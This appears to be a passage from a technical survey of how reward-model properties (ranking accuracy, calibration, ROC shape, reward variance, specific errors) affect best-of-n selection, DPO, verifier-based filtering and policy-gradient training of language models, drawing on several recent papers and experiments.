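A developer who labels DPO pairs with A, B or C gets the same winner in all six possible pairs, and so the same trained model. With such labels, changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect DPO, just as it doesn't affect best-of-n.

The derivation of DPO starts from the KL-penalized objective, where gaps matter, and assumes noisy judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With such judges, the size of the gap between two responses determines how often each one wins. They would prefer response 4 to response 3 in 73% of comparisons if the responses' hidden strengths were the scores of A, in 95% if they were those of B, and in 50.2% if they were those of C. A reward model that always marks the higher score as the winner removes this information. A developer could keep it by choosing each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

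### Comparisons across prompts

The procedures so far compare scores only within a prompt, but a fixed acceptance threshold applies the same cutoff to every prompt. Suppose a system keeps drawing responses until one scores above 2.5. With A or B it stops at response 4, and with C it never stops. If the developer adds 1 to every score of A, the system also accepts response 3, although the KL-penalized optimum would be unchanged. A fixed threshold is reliable only if a score of 2.5 means the same thing on every prompt.

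Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, tried to save computation by stopping generation early. For a single language model and reward model, the median score varied too widely across 100 prompts to use a common threshold. They instead set the target for each prompt at the 99th percentile of the scores that the policy's own responses would get, and estimated when to stop as the responses came in. Their method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses on average. A percentile doesn't need a common scale, but it measures only how good a response is relative to the policy's other responses to the same prompt. If they are all bad, a bad response can still reach the 99th percentile.

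Filtering a training set raises the same issue when a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from all prompts together. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much score differences between prompts affect this selection. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt from each score. The subtraction cannot change the ranking within a prompt, so ranking accuracy and best-of-n stay the same.

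The selected responses nevertheless got worse after the subtraction for all six main reward models in the study. Their average helpfulness had been between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, and it fell by between 0.07 and 0.33. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and one of these had the largest drop. This is somewhat surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. The constants those models learned were useful anyway, but the loss doesn't guarantee that another model's would be.

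Training can also improve these constants directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, one only on the differences between ratings within each prompt and the other on each prompt's average rating as well. The first ranked slightly more pairs correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when the models selected responses across prompts, the second model's selections were rated 0.12 points higher on average. A developer who compared the two by accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering. About a quarter of the variation in the human ratings in the 378-prompt test was between prompts. The constants would matter less where responses are about equally good on every prompt.

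### Matching the data to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) offers a general way to decide whether a kind of data is good enough for a given use. It treats a data source as a function $f$ from rewards to data. For example, $f(r)$ could be the list of winners when an error-free judge compares every pair of responses. With unlimited data, a learner can find a reward $r'$ that fits, meaning that $f(r') = f(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. If several rewards fit, the learner can't tell from the data which one is $r^*$.

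A use of the reward is a second function, $g$, which turns a reward into a result such as a trained policy. The data are sufficient for that use if

$$f(r') = f(r^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r') = g(r^*).$$

Data is sufficient for an optimizer if any two rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. A, B and C all fit the same error-free list of winners. They give the same policy under best-of-4, so the list is sufficient for best-of-4. It isn't sufficient for KL-penalized training, because a learner with unlimited error-free comparisons could end up with any of the three proxies, and so with a true reward of 2.08, 2.31 or 1.01.

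Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can contain more information than error-free ones because, as with DPO, the frequency of each choice reflects the size of the gap. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If judges picked the wrong response 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the better response in every pair would win 90% of the time, and the frequencies would show only the order.

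Even without a KL penalty, getting the order right can be insufficient. Skalse and colleagues find this in environments where the same action can lead to different outcomes. A reward there can rank single outcomes correctly but rank mixtures of them incorrectly, as with the earlier proxy that scored three responses 1, 0.9 and 0.

The results on comparisons allow judges to compare behavior from different starting points, which leaves at most one constant undetermined for the whole reward. People who label language-model data normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. With one constant per prompt, the framework gives the following matches.

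| Use of the scores | Changes that leave the result the same | Data that suffice in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any order-preserving change on each prompt | Error-free comparisons |
| DPO, with the higher score always marked as the winner | Any order-preserving change on each prompt | Error-free comparisons |
| KL-penalized training | A constant added on each prompt | Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise |
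| GRPO with groups of three or more | A constant and a positive change of scale on each prompt | Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise |
| Keeping the top share of responses from all prompts | One order-preserving change for all prompts together | Accurate ratings on a common scale |
| Fixed acceptance threshold | Changes that move no score across the threshold | Accurate ratings on a common scale |

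Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less undetermined about the reward than either does alone, provided the two sources leave different things undetermined. A practical example is the reward model that learned both the rating differences within prompts and the average rating of each prompt.

These results assume unlimited data and judges who fit the learner's model of them exactly, so they describe the best a data source could do. The test is also all-or-nothing, so a proxy with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.01 fails it for KL-penalized training, as B does, even though it produces almost the same policy as A.

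## Selection needs the top of the ranking to be right

Razin and colleagues give a short proof that no reward model can beat a perfect ranker at best-of-$n$. A perfect ranker orders any $n$ responses drawn from the policy as the true reward does, so the response it puts first has the highest true reward in the set. Another reward model can at best pick an equally good one. This holds for every set of draws, so it also holds on average, for every policy and every $n$.

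The proof requires only that the right response rank first in each set. Real reward models get many pairs wrong. The five that Razin and colleagues trained correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. How well selection works with such models depends heavily on where in the ranking the errors fall.

The prompt in the earlier example has four responses, with starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One proxy swaps the two worst responses in its ranking, and another swaps the two best. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. The table shows the expected true reward under best-of-n.

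| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Two worst swapped | 1.00 | 1.87 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Two best swapped | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.02 | 2.00 |

With four draws, the error at the bottom does slightly more harm than the error at the top, because the sample sometimes contains only the two common, poor responses. With 16 draws, the error at the bottom hardly matters, but the proxy with the error at the top returns the second-best response almost every time.

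Accuracy can still be a useful guide to best-of-n performance across many reward models, probably because models that make fewer errors overall also tend to make fewer at the top of the ranking. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and best-of-n results.

### Picking among accepted answers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives a ranking with two levels. Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled answer is correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The system samples $n$ answers and returns a random one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often the system returns a correct answer.

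The verifier accepts a single draw with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$, and the draw is both accepted and correct with probability $a = tp$. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is $1-(1-s)^n$. Each accepted answer is correct with probability $a/s$, however many others there are, so a random pick among them is correct with the same probability. The success rate is therefore

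$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big).$$

As $n$ grows, the factor in brackets approaches 1 and the success rate approaches $a/s$. More draws cannot raise it above this ceiling.

With a verifier that has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time has $a = 0.18$ and $s = 0.26$, so the ceiling is 0.69. A problem that it solves 1% of the time has $a = 0.009$ and $s = 0.108$, so the ceiling is 0.08. In 300 draws on the harder problem, at least one answer is correct with 95% probability. But the verifier accepts about 30 wrong answers and 3 correct ones, so the system usually returns a wrong one.

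The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Selection can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most $t/f$, which is 9 here. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the ceiling on the harder problem would rise only from 0.083 to 0.092. If it instead accepted 1% of wrong answers rather than 10%, the ceiling would rise to 0.48. On hard problems, then, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. False acceptances matter less when $n$ is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most $nf$ compared with a verifier that has the same $t$ and never accepts a wrong answer.

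A system can also reach the ceiling by drawing until the verifier first accepts. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that this takes $1/s$ draws on average, which is 3.8 for the easier problem and 9.3 for the harder one. They relate the loss from false acceptances to the difference $t - f$. With no limit on how far the output may move from the policy, the loss is

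$$(1-p)\Big(1 - \frac{p\,(t-f)}{s}\Big),$$

which equals $1 - a/s$. The difference alone doesn't determine the loss, because $s$ depends on $t$ and $f$ too. A verifier with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0$ has the same difference as the one above, but it never accepts a wrong answer.

Real verifiers can have much higher false acceptance rates. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so $t/f$ was only about 1.8. Asking nine times and taking the majority verdict did not help. It raised acceptance of correct answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most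 judges make.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 points at $n = 64$. Putting the judges' average acceptance rates into the formula would have predicted a gain of 10 points. That forecast is too high because the formula applies to one problem at a time, and the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

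### The strict end of the ROC curve

A developer can turn a reward model into an accept-or-reject verifier by setting a threshold on its score. At a very high threshold the verifier accepts nothing, and as the threshold falls, it accepts more correct and more wrong answers. Plotting $t$ against $f$ for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which ends at the point where the verifier accepts everything. The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is the reward model's ranking accuracy on pairs with one correct and one wrong answer.

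Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that if every answer is either right or wrong, the success of best-of-n on a problem depends only on $p$ and this curve. For $n = 2$, the area $A$ is enough. Two correct draws always succeed and two wrong ones always fail. A mixed pair, which has a probability of $2p(1-p)$, succeeds with probability $A$. The gain over a single draw is then

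$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A - p = p(1-p)(2A-1).$$

For larger $n$, the success rate is an integral along the curve. Write $t(f)$ for the true acceptance rate at the threshold whose false acceptance rate is $f$, and $\psi(f)$ for the chance that a random draw scores below that threshold:

$$1 - n(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{\,n-1}\,df, \qquad \psi(f) = p\,\big(1-t(f)\big) + (1-p)(1-f).$$

The integral adds up the ways in which a wrong answer can win. For it to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, hence the power. $\psi$ is largest at strict thresholds, where $f$ is near zero, and when $n$ is large, the power makes every other part of the curve negligible. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $m$, the success rate approaches

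$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}.$$

This is the same ceiling as before, with $m$ replacing $t/f$. If some correct answers outscore every wrong answer, the curve starts above the origin and the success rate approaches 1.

Two verifiers can have the same area and very different ceilings. Suppose a strict one accepts 82% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and a lenient one accepts all correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, both have an area of 0.90. For $p = 0.2$, their success rates are:

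| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 33% | 52% | 87% | 91% |
| Lenient | 20% | 33% | 46% | 56% | 56% |

Two draws would not be enough to tell them apart. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the success rate of best-of-n would level off below 100%, other verifiers could match it almost exactly up to any given $n$ and then approach 0% or 100%. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, more draws can't lower the success rate, but a small experiment still isn't enough to predict where it will level off. Without that condition, the success rate can fall, as it does at large $n$ with some learned reward models.

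The same pattern appeared in their experiments, where language models acted as verifiers, scoring a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. On one problem, several verifiers gave almost the same success rate up to three draws, after which the rates diverged. Across the full test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few draws but noticeably differently with more.

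A scorer whose top choices are reliable on one subject may fail on another. Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a system that merges many weak verifiers. The highest-scoring answer was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges' selections. On GPQA, it was correct on about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call.

Pooling answers to many tasks can also make the area misleading. For software agents, Iyengar measured an area of 0.79 when comparing patches from different tasks and 0.75 when comparing patches for the same task. The verifier gave higher scores on easier tasks, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help choose among attempts at one task.

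### When the size of a score matters

Best-of-n always returns one of its answers. A system that may stop early or decline to answer needs a threshold, and therefore calibrated scores.

Even a threshold that looks reasonable can make results worse. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix real software problems, Iyengar used a language model to estimate the probability that a patch was correct. With one attempt per problem, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of problems. Submitting only patches with an estimate of at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the threshold rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. With two attempts a lenient threshold worked, and with four or more a stricter one did. With two or more attempts, though, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold tested. These comparisons count a missing patch as no better than a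 wrong one, so a developer who would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still want a threshold.

A threshold can also stop working when the policy changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about as many as expected by chance. The larger model's answers scored higher overall. A new threshold can correct for that shift, and the shift doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. On a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o.

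Stopping early saves computation if the threshold is right. Dorner and colleagues prove that drawing samples until one scores above a threshold does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. The advantage disappears as the number of draws grows. In Iyengar's simulations of programming contests, stopping at the first program that passed the public tests gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points on average.

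Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, stop even earlier, while the policy is still writing its answers. Their verifier reads the policy's internal states for all the candidates together and estimates the probability that each is correct. They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. Whenever the model wrote a word such as "Wait", the system prompted it for its current answer, and all the attempts stopped once the estimated probability for one of these answers passed the threshold. The method matched the accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time.

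In a separate test, the new verifier raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6%. Kim and colleagues attribute both gains to better calibration, but calibration alone cannot explain the best-of-64 gain, because rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change which candidate is selected. The verifier must also have ranked the candidates better, perhaps because its input showed which of them agreed.

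**Abstaining** requires a reliable score for the selected answer. *Critique to Verify* (2025) has a model write several critiques of each solution and scores the solution by the share that judge it correct. The system declines to answer if the solutions that reached the chosen answer have an average score below a threshold.

Selection changes which answers the system returns, so a developer has to check calibration on the selected answers, not only on single draws. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with $p = 0.8$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.01$, and the verifier again has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. With one draw per prompt, 86% of the accepted answers are correct, so the calibrated confidence for an accepted answer is 86%. If the system instead draws until it has an accepted answer for every prompt, those answers are correct 97% of the time on easy prompts and 8% on hard ones, or 53% overall.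 Kim and colleagues checked the answers selected by best-of-64 and found that the scores were still well calibrated.

**Weighted voting** adds up the scores of candidates that give the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose one candidate answers 12 with a score of 0.9, and two answer 15 with a score of 0.5 each. Best-of-3 returns 12, but voting returns 15, by 1.0 to 0.9. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but 12 then wins the vote by 0.81 to 0.50. So voting depends on the size of the scores, even though it never compares scores from different prompts.

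*Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that weighted voting beat both best-of-n and plain majority voting on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with eight or more solutions per problem. One likely reason is that a single wrong answer with a very high score is less likely to win. The disadvantage is that rare correct answers are also less likely to win. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that best-of-n with a strong verifier can find a correct answer that appears too rarely for plain voting to choose.

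**Filtering samples for fine-tuning** raises the same problem as abstaining. Suppose the developer in the example with easy and hard prompts samples one answer per prompt and keeps every accepted answer. Then 86% of the training set is correct, but only 8% of its answers to hard prompts are correct. If the developer instead keeps sampling until every prompt has one accepted answer, so that hard prompts are well represented, 47% of the training set is wrong.

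To make 90% of the kept answers correct, the verifier would need a $t/f$ of 2.25 on the easy prompts and 891 on the hard ones. With a score calibrated on each prompt, the developer can keep answers that score at least 0.9. On a hard prompt, few answers, perhaps none, would pass.

The ceiling also applies to KL-penalized training with an accept-or-reject reward. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty goes to zero, the optimum approaches the policy's own distribution over accepted answers. On each prompt, an answer drawn from this limiting distribution is correct with probability $a/s$, the same as selection with unlimited draws. Actual training runs usually stop well before this limit.

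## Policy-gradient training needs separation between likely responses, and some errors help it

Best-of-n uses the scores once, but policy-gradient training updates a model step by step, and a developer can run only a limited number of steps. How fast a reward improves the policy therefore matters, as well as what policy it would eventually produce. The speed depends on how much the proxy's scores differ between the responses the policy actually gives, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure those differences.

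Reward variance measures this separation. Let $V$ be the policy's expected score on a prompt $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The expression on the right is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent responses. In the earlier example with four responses, proxies A (0, 1, 2, 3) and C (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) both rank the responses perfectly, but A's scores have a variance of 1 under the starting policy, while C's have a variance of 0.0001.

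The policy can cause a low variance, as can small units. Suppose a proxy scores one response 1 and every other response 0. If the policy writes that response with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for a policy that writes it half the time and about 0.001 for a policy that writes it once in a thousand draws. The scores are the same in both cases, so a reward model's variance is defined only for a given policy.

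### Why a small variance gives a small gradient

A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the logit. The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has one adjustable logit $\theta_y$ for every complete response. Raising that logit changes the expected score at the rate

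$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big).$$

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squares of these rates:

$$\|\nabla V\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y) - V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - V\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}.$$

The inequality holds because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability. So the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores, however much room there is for improvement. If all the likely responses are about equally bad, the gradient is close to zero.

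Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar bound for models that write one token at a time:

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6 L \gamma \cdot \mathrm{Var}^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of a response and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits react to the model's parameters. They showed that PPO's gradient vanishes in the same way at the start of each round of updates. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses need not have this problem, because its gradient can be large even when the policy hardly ever writes the example.

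The problem also appeared in experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two small and now old language models. In three of seven datasets, many prompts had a reward standard deviation near zero and a low average reward, and reinforcement learning did little to raise it. The Adam optimizer did not fix this because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute little compared with the others. A higher learning rate did not fix it either. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning helped more. On some datasets, fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the prompts let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

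### Three theorems about speed

A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues ruled this out in their later work on reward models as teachers. They showed that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy cannot move quickly to a place where the gradient is steeper. Their Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum training time. For the expected reward on any prompt to rise by a given amount, training must last at least

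$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}[\mathrm{Var}]\big)^{1/3}}.$$

The variance is measured for the proxy under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to both the proxy and the true reward, with or without a KL penalty. The factor $c$ depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

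For tabular policies, the proof gives a stronger bound, with an exponent of −1/2 instead of −1/3. Without a KL penalty, proxy C fits this exponent exactly. Its variance is 10,000 times smaller than A's, and training on it takes 100 times as long because every gradient is 100 times smaller.

Theorem 2 compares a perfectly accurate reward with one that gets almost every pair wrong. For any starting policy, there are two such rewards for which the accurate one takes arbitrarily longer to raise the true reward by a given amount. The proof constructs them:

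- The slow reward puts all responses in the right order but keeps all scores within $1/T$ of each other. Its variance is then at most $1/T^2$, so the training time grows in proportion to $T$, which can be any number.
- The fast reward gives a score of 1 to a single good response. All other responses get scores near zero, lower than the good response's starting probability, and in the wrong order. The average score is then above all of these low scores, so only the good response scores above average, and its probability keeps rising. The time needed is at most proportional to one divided by its starting probability.

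With $N$ possible responses, the fast reward can be right only on pairs that include the good response. These make up $2/N$ of all pairs, so with 1,000 responses its accuracy is at most 0.2%.

The slow reward in this construction is slow mostly because its scores are on a small scale, and a developer could fix that by multiplying them. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward can also have low variance for one policy and high variance for others, if it gives a high score to a response that the first policy hardly ever writes. Multiplying the scores works poorly in that case, as it did for proxy B. The full version of the theorem also covers almost any pair of accuracy levels. At nearly every level some rewards are slow and others fast, so the theorem does not imply that accurate rewards are bad for training.

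Theorem 3 states that the better of two rewards can depend on the starting policy. Suppose there are two good responses, and each reward gives +1 to one of them and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the first good response 20% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, its reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward and 0.0004 under the second. It therefore learns quickly from the first reward and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the two probabilities swapped. The theorem compares policies with the same expected true reward, so the result isn't due to one policy starting out better than the other.

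All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Theorems 2 and 3 also assume tabular policies, in which making one polite answer more likely does not make other polite answers more likely, although it usually would in a language model. The theorems establish that accuracy alone cannot guarantee fast learning, but experiments are needed to find out how often that matters.

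### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the first two theorems with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and kept the other 8,284 prompts for training the policy. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward.

The five reward models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy itself: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining pairs were UltraFeedback's own, which other models had written. The researchers also built a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They trained the policy with RLOO on each of these six rewards and on the true reward.

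| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one epoch, which in this software covers half of the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of responses, had the highest correlation, at 0.940. Variance had an even stronger correlation with the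 gain in the proxy reward, at 0.982, but that gain is useful only if the proxy rewards the right responses.

These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Including that model is enough to make accuracy look like a poor predictor. The five trained models rank in exactly the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so they cannot show which of the two matters. Only the designed model separates the two, and it confirms that accuracy is not enough.

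The result for variance was also weaker in other settings. Razin and colleagues ran four more versions of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three of which changed the fine-tuning data, the simulated true reward or the score normalization. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was between 0.26 and 0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 in three versions but only 0.29 in the version with different fine-tuning data, where the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances.

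In the main experiment, the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, which made its total variance 1. A reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the true reward's variance lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts, and RLOO cannot use it because RLOO only compares responses to the same prompt.

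One of the four additional versions instead divided each reward by the square root of its average reward variance. All the rewards then had the same average variance, so Theorem 1 no longer distinguished between them. But their average variances before this division still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in the proxy. So variance seems to indicate something besides the size of the updates. Perhaps it reflects how much of what a reward measures can change between draws, and so how much the policy can learn to change.

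The advantage of the high-variance proxies did not last. The reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Policies trained with accurate rewards also usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. The longest runs lasted six epochs, or three passes through the prompts, so the results mostly describe short training, where speed matters more than in a long run.

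### Which errors matter

Reward variance summarizes the spread of the scores but does not show what happens when a particular score is wrong. Shang and colleagues studied this by following the logits during training. For a tabular policy and very small steps, each logit moves at the rate given by the gradient formula:

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big).$$

Each response's logit moves at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre response has 0.8, and three bad responses have −1 each. The policy initially gives the best response a probability of 5%, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. The table shows how fast the logits move at the start under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

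| | Best | Mediocre | Each bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Logit movement under the true reward | +0.050 | +0.400 | −0.150 |
| Logit movement under the proxy | +0.095 | −0.050 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the average score is 0, so both the best and the mediocre response are above average. But the mediocre response is ten times as likely as the best one, and its logit rises eight times as fast. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best response becomes less likely at first, at a rate of about 0.004 per unit of time. Under the proxy, the average score is −0.9 and only the best response is above it, so its probability rises at a rate of about 0.006.

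The true reward causes more trouble once the policy has settled on the mediocre response. If the policy writes that response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the best response gains probability at a rate of only 0.00004, because it is rare and scores only 0.2 higher. Training eventually reaches the best response, but it can stall for a very long time first.

Before training, reward variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the proxy, yet training is faster with the proxy. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under the true reward collapses during training. It is 0.0004 when 99% of responses are mediocre and 1% are the best. A developer who measured variance only before training would have chosen the slower reward. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which sets a minimum training time but doesn't guarantee that training with a high-variance reward will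 be fast.

A theorem generalizes this example to a policy that starts with a very small probability $p_0$ of giving the best response. Training on the true reward takes at least a time proportional to $p_0^{-14/13}$, while training on the proxy takes at most a time proportional to $p_0^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without bound as $p_0$ approaches zero, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, and making it ten times larger requires a $p_0$ that is $10^{13}$ times smaller. The example also falls outside the theorem's conditions. With a mediocre reward of 0.8, they allow the bad responses a combined starting probability of at most 8%, but in the example it is 45%. The stall still appeared in the simulations, including some that estimated the gradient from samples.

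The same formula shows that some errors do little harm. If a response scores below the average, its logit falls even if its exact score is wrong. In the example, a proxy could give one of the bad responses −0.5 instead of −1, and that response would still lose probability. With exact gradients, the average score never falls during training, so a response that starts below it stays below. The main exception is the best response, where a low score is harmful because the policy needs to learn to produce that response.

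Errors on improbable responses also do little harm at first, because the policy gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if a proxy is wrong only about responses with a small enough combined starting probability, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward up to a chosen time. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with that time, so the result offers little assurance about long runs. In their linear model with features of length 1, suppose the maximum error is 2 and the policy may differ from the one trained on the true reward by at most 1% in total variation, meaning that no set of responses differs in probability by more than one percentage point. The wrongly scored responses may then have a combined starting probability of about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time, and about 2 in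 100 billion for two units.

Two kinds of error are harmful. A bad response that scores higher than the best one can lead to overoptimization. The harm is less obvious when a bad response gets a middling score, below that of the best one. Training can still stall on that response if the policy produces it more often than the best one, as happened with the mediocre response in the example.

Whether a low score for a mediocre response helps depends on how the model represents the responses. A language model shares parameters among responses, so raising one logit also changes others. If the mediocre and the best response have similar internal features, learning to write the first also makes the second more likely. Shang and colleagues show that a middling score may then be necessary for the policy to reach the best response. If the two responses' features point in opposite directions, the stall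 gets worse. A half-finished proof and a complete one may well have similar features, whereas a polite refusal and a helpful answer may not. Scores alone don't show which responses have similar features, so the theory doesn't give developers a rule for which mediocre responses to mark down.

### When partial credit slows learning

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on instructions that a program can check. They took 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. A response was correct only if it met both. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO under two reward schemes. The partial scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the binary scheme gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Because a program could check whether a response was correct, the experiment did not need a learned model as the true reward.

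When the policy met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both schemes usually worked. When one constraint was much easier, the partial scheme could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the binary scheme could lead it to learn both. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. A response that meets only the easy constraint corresponds to the mediocre response in the theory. It is common, scores above average at first, and draws the policy away from the rarer response that meets both.

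There were exceptions in both directions. For some pairs of constraints with very different starting probabilities, the policy learned both quickly under partial credit, and in some of those cases it failed under the binary scheme. In the main experiment, the binary scheme succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the other half the policy learned neither constraint. Results varied even with a fixed random seed, because of small differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations.

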